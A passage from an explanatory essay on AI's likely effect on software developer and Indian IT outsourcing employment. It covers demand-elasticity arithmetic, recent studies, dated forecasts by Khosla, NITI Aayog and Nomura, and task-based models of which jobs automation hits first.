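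### The arithmetic of jobs

Suppose each programmer produces A times as much as before and the price of software falls in step, to 1/A of its old level. Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to price with the price elasticity of demand, e. When the price falls by 1%, buyers order about e% more, so a fall to 1/A raises orders by a factor of A^e. Each programmer also produces A times as much, so the number of jobs changes by a factor of

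A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1).

| Demand response | Output per worker up 25% (A = 1.25) | Output doubles (A = 2) | Output rises fivefold (A = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | −11% | −29% | −55% |
| e = 1 | no change | no change | no change |
| e = 1.5 | +12% | +41% | +124% |

Whether jobs rise or fall depends only on e, while A determines by how much. Under these assumptions, clients' total spending on software also changes by a factor of A^(e − 1), so jobs rise only if clients spend more in total after the price falls.

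In practice, the price may fall by less than the labor needed. In the renewal example, AI let 70 people do the work of 100, but the retailer's bill fell by only 25%. Keeping all 100 employed would require the retailer to order 43% more work in response, which means an e of about 1.24. The threshold is higher still if suppliers keep more of the saving.

The formula also assumes that new software needs people in the same proportion as old software. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) treats this as a separate condition for job growth, which requires both that demand respond strongly to price and that technology be a poor substitute for labour.

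*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops that assumption in a simulated labour market where AI can also fill the new positions. The formula predicts more jobs when e is 1.5, but unemployment in the simulation rose by 7.2 percentage points. With e at 4, it rose by only 0.7 points because companies grew enough to use both AI and people. These results come from a simulation, so they show only that an e slightly above 1 may not be enough for employment to grow.

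### How strongly demand for software responds

There seems to be no direct estimate of e for programmers' work. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), a paper on AI and software production, treats the question as open. The available estimates cover related markets or rely on broad totals.

Cloud computing is the closest related market. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates of how customers respond to the price of rented computing power. A study of Amazon's early customers put e at 1.2 in 2013. More recent work puts it between 0.63 and 0.94 for most types of rented machine, and another study found about 0.5. The lower estimates could mean the market is maturing, but they could also reflect differences in the studies' methods. Companies need programmers before they can use more computing power, so demand for programmers' work may respond differently.

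Evidence from India's exports is less encouraging for optimists. *An empirical analysis of sectoral export demand elasticities* uses data from 1994 to 2021 and finds that foreign demand for both goods and services responds weakly to price and strongly to buyers' income. Lower Indian prices can lead buyers to switch from other countries' suppliers as well as to buy more, so total world demand should respond to price even more weakly.

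But its conclusion concerns a weaker rupee, and Indian software suppliers bill mostly in dollars, so when the rupee falls, their margins widen and the client's bill may not change. Malik and Velan (2020), in *An analysis of IT software and service exports from India*, studied software and IT service exports alone from 1980 to 2017 and found that the exchange rate had a substantial long-run effect on them.

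The case for a high e comes from American totals. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, the Boston University economist Bessen (2026) finds that software output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, by about 9.3% a year, so companies needed more developers. The United States had a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. The employer survey has only 1.69 million, probably because Bessen used a broader count.

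Bessen doesn't calculate e, but his figures imply an upper limit. If prices fell in step with productivity and caused all the growth in output, e would be about 2.3 at the earlier rate of productivity growth and 1.5 at the later one. But smartphones, online shopping and a growing economy would have raised demand even without lower prices. If demand would have grown by more than about 5% a year at constant prices, e was below 1 even at the earlier rate. At the later rate, e was below 1 if demand would have grown by more than about 3% a year.

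Recent employment growth also raises doubts. If e is above 1, faster productivity growth should speed up job growth, other things being equal. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists found that the number of American coders has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before. Changing conditions in the industries that employ coders don't explain the slowdown. It is not what a high e would predict, though prices may not have fallen in step with productivity, or other causes may have weakened demand.

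*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a moderate increase in new apps on four large app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. People have limited time to spend on apps, so this may be weak evidence about the software that banks and insurers commission for themselves. Growth at companies that adopt AI isn't conclusive either because, as Raymond and Dillon warn, those companies may be taking business from competitors.

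A is also uncertain, and for software as a whole it was probably modest until early 2026. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies to March 2026. Adopting AI agents raised lines of code by 30% but did not clearly raise the amount of finished work, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. The extra code waited for human review. At A = 1.12, jobs would fall by about 6% if e is 0.5 and rise by about 6% if e is 1.5, changes that a hiring boom or slump could easily hide. The discounts of 25% or more that outsourcing clients demand imply a much larger A for routine work, unless suppliers are paying for them out of profit.

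### What the optimists take from history

Automation has made developers more productive for decades, through better languages, automated testing, cloud computing and free shared code. By Bessen's measure, output per developer rose by about 150% between 2003 and 2025 while the number of developers grew. He sees no reason why a further 50% rise in output per developer should reduce their number.

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software development into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a result that somebody will answer for. AI has compressed the second part. They cite earlier studies that found developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding. Even if AI cut that time to zero and added no checking, output per developer would rise by between 10% and 156%. They therefore expect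 companies to want more engineers as software gets cheaper, and they think demand for code is far from saturated.

Their historical evidence for strong demand is the growth of American programming from almost no jobs in 1950 to millions. But Bessen's own comparison with textiles shows that such growth can end. Machines removed most of the labour from making cloth in the 19th century, and employment grew because people bought so much more of it. By the middle of the 20th century buyers had enough cloth and further price cuts no longer created jobs, so a forecast based on the mills' earlier growth would have failed badly after decades of being accurate.

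### Why AI may be different

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sorts participants in the wider debate on AI and jobs by when they expect AI to do many work tasks reliably and how strong they think the forces creating new jobs are. These correspond roughly to A and e. People who think AI breaks with the past mostly expect a much larger A, and some also doubt that the new work will go to programmers.

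The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla told the Hindustan Times that AI differs from smartphones or the internet because it "replicates cognitive labor itself", according to American Bazaar. Earlier tools took over one step and left the neighbouring steps to people, whereas AI agents can draft a specification, write the code, test it and review it. *We are all Product Engineers now* (Seldo, 2026), a software developer's ten-year forecast, predicts that agents will eventually take over reviewing, testing, releasing and monitoring, because nothing structural prevents them from learning to do so.

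AI is also improving faster than earlier tools did. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in just over a year, whereas suppliers had most of a decade to retrain workers as software robots and the cloud spread. Each extra task an AI system does costs little. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) argues that "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that could do a whole remote job, would undercut even the low wages that made offshoring attractive. Poorer countries would then lose an industry that both employs and trains their workers.

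Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the outer layers resist automation for reasons other than limits in AI's capability. Once AI can make a decision, every competitor can use it to make the same one, so companies have to look to harder decisions for an advantage. Laws and professional norms can also require a person to be accountable. On cost, they point to the time supervision takes. In one set of logged coding sessions, only 44% of the code that agents wrote remained in what the developers saved. This agrees with the earlier cost formula, in which hours of checking matter more than the price of AI. Epoch AI also recently found that no model met the standard it sets for its own employees, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor for now.

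The reply shows that some people will still make decisions about software and answer for it, but not how many. If one engineer with agents can do the deciding and delivering for a project that used to need ten people, a human still does both, but the project needs nine fewer people. There is also little reassurance here for a supplier's juniors, because a client that writes the specification and approves the result buys only the coding in between. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about software engineers even if outsourced coders lose their work.

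The two sides also disagree about who would write the extra software. Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, argues that cheaper code leads to more software but fewer developers, because companies are short of good ideas and because restaurant owners and teachers who never employed developers will build their own programs. Seldo agrees that agents will take most of the work but sees no limit to the software people need, citing dentists and schools that have poor websites because they can't afford better ones.

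Narayanan and Kapoor note that enthusiasts said Fortran, Cobol and the database language SQL would let everyone program, and none of them did. That record is a weaker guide to AI tools, because people had to learn those languages, whereas an AI tool accepts ordinary English. Narayanan and Kapoor's better point is that users must still be able to judge whether the result is right. A restaurant owner can tell whether a booking page works, but probably not whether it stores customers' card numbers safely.

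### Forecasts with a deadline

In February 2026 Khosla said that IT and back-office outsourcing services would disappear "almost certainly within the next five years", Business Today (2026) reports. In September 2025 he had also predicted that they would last five more years, according to Rediff's *AI* (2025), so his deadline has moved back by about five months. Khosla invests in technology companies, which benefit when people believe that AI will replace whole industries.

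If "disappear" means a 90% fall, revenue would have to shrink by about 37% a year for five years. Over the year to September 2026, revenue grew at all five of the largest Indian suppliers. That is evidence against Khosla's forecast but doesn't refute it, because long contracts could delay the fall. Renaming is a bigger obstacle to checking the forecast. Khosla expects India to sell AI-based services instead, and Tech Mahindra has already given its software maintenance business an AI name, so total revenue and staff numbers are a fairer test than what the companies call their work.

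NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) gives two scenarios for India's technology workers, including those employed outside the technology industry. There were 7.5 to 8 million of them in 2023, and by 2031 their number either falls to 6 million or rises to 10 million, a change of roughly 3% a year in either direction. NITI Aayog assumes that IT services revenue will grow 3% to 9% a year and that the price per worker will rise 5% to 8% a year. Headcount grows only if revenue rises faster than the price per worker, so at 3% revenue growth it would shrink by about 2% to 5% a year.

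So far neither scenario fits well. Revenue at the four largest suppliers has grown more slowly than the lowest rate in NITI Aayog's range. On its assumptions their workforces should be shrinking, yet they added about 15,000 people between April and September 2026. The price per worker is probably rising more slowly than NITI Aayog assumed. Nasscom estimates that the whole industry's workforce grew by 2.3% in FY26, which is closer to the path to 10 million workers than to the path to 6 million.

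The roadmap attributes the difference between its scenarios to government action on AI skills, but a final count in 2031 couldn't confirm that, because clients' demand will also affect the result. Nasscom and the consultancy BCG helped prepare the roadmap, and both could gain from a national training programme.

Analysts who expect AI work to replace the work suppliers lose rarely give numbers. In Frontier's *The Hand-Coding Ban Is Coming. The IT Jobs Apocalypse Isn't* (2026), the analyst Dion Hinchcliffe says that demand for business results "may explode", but gives no amount or date. Nomura is more specific, forecasting that AI's share of the Indian industry's business could rise from about 10% to between 15% and 20% by March 2028. If all other revenue shrank by 1.5% a quarter, as TCS's recently did, total revenue in March 2028 would be between 3% lower and 3% higher than it is now. New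 work would roughly replace the lost revenue but provide almost no growth.

| Forecast | Deadline | What would prove it wrong | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla: IT and back-office services disappear | February 2031 | A large industry still selling this work under any name | Revenue and staff growing slowly |
| NITI Aayog, low scenario: 6 million technology workers | 2031 | A workforce that stays level or grows | Industry workforce up 2.3% in FY26 |
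| NITI Aayog, high scenario: 10 million | 2031 | Yearly growth that stays well below 3% | Growth slightly too slow |
| Nomura: AI provides 15% to 20% of business | March 2028 | A share still near 10%, or a higher share with falling total revenue | Just over 10% at TCS and Infosys |

### Outsourced work as an early sign

An outsourced job usually contains fewer tasks than an employee's. Imas explains why this matters in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, using a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. In the model, a job's output is the quality of its tasks multiplied together, so doing one task badly reduces the value of the others.

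Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. Output is then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If AI takes over two of the tasks and does them half as well, at a quality of 1, the worker can spend four hours on each of the other two, and output is still 16 (4 × 4 × 1 × 1). If the AI matches the worker's old quality, output rises to 64. In reality, doubling the time spent on a task rarely doubles its quality, so the gain would be smaller. A worker whose job consisted only of the two automated tasks would have no other tasks to spend the freed time on.

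Employers also have more reason to automate a job with few tasks. A $10 million system that takes over the only task in a job saves the company the whole wage, but if the job has 19 other tasks, the company still has to pay somebody to do them. Testers who only run scripts and junior developers who only code to a specification are therefore more exposed to automation, and outsourcing contracts deliberately created many such jobs.

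Job losses among outsourced workers should therefore be an early warning for employees with similarly narrow jobs. This fits the record so far. Freelance software work declined before large companies cut junior hiring for coding-heavy roles, and experienced staff showed no comparable pattern, so freelance losses are a better guide to the prospects of a new graduate who codes all day than to those of a senior engineer.

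AI may even increase demand for other employees. A company that stops posting small jobs on Upwork because its own staff can do them with AI has moved that work in-house. To test this, researchers would need to see whether companies that cut outsourcing then hire more people or just get more work from existing staff. Stevens's data can't show this because they cover payments to freelance platforms but not payrolls.

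Clients may also end outsourcing contracts because of what they expect AI to do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Harvard Business Review survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. Contracts are easier to end than jobs, so cuts based on expectations will probably affect suppliers first, and some will prove mistaken. According to NITI Aayog, the payments company Klarna began rehiring human agents after deciding that relying on chatbots alone had lowered its service quality.

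Employees have mostly kept their jobs so far, but that is not strong evidence that they will keep them. A reader of Imas's essay pointed out that if companies invest in automating a job only when a few tasks are left, the job could become steadily more valuable and then vanish quickly. Freelance contracts would give little warning of this, because they rarely include the tasks that still protect employees. Code review times would be a better indicator. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after companies adopted agents. If review times began to fall while the amount of code kept rising, the bottleneck that now protects many engineers would be disappearing.
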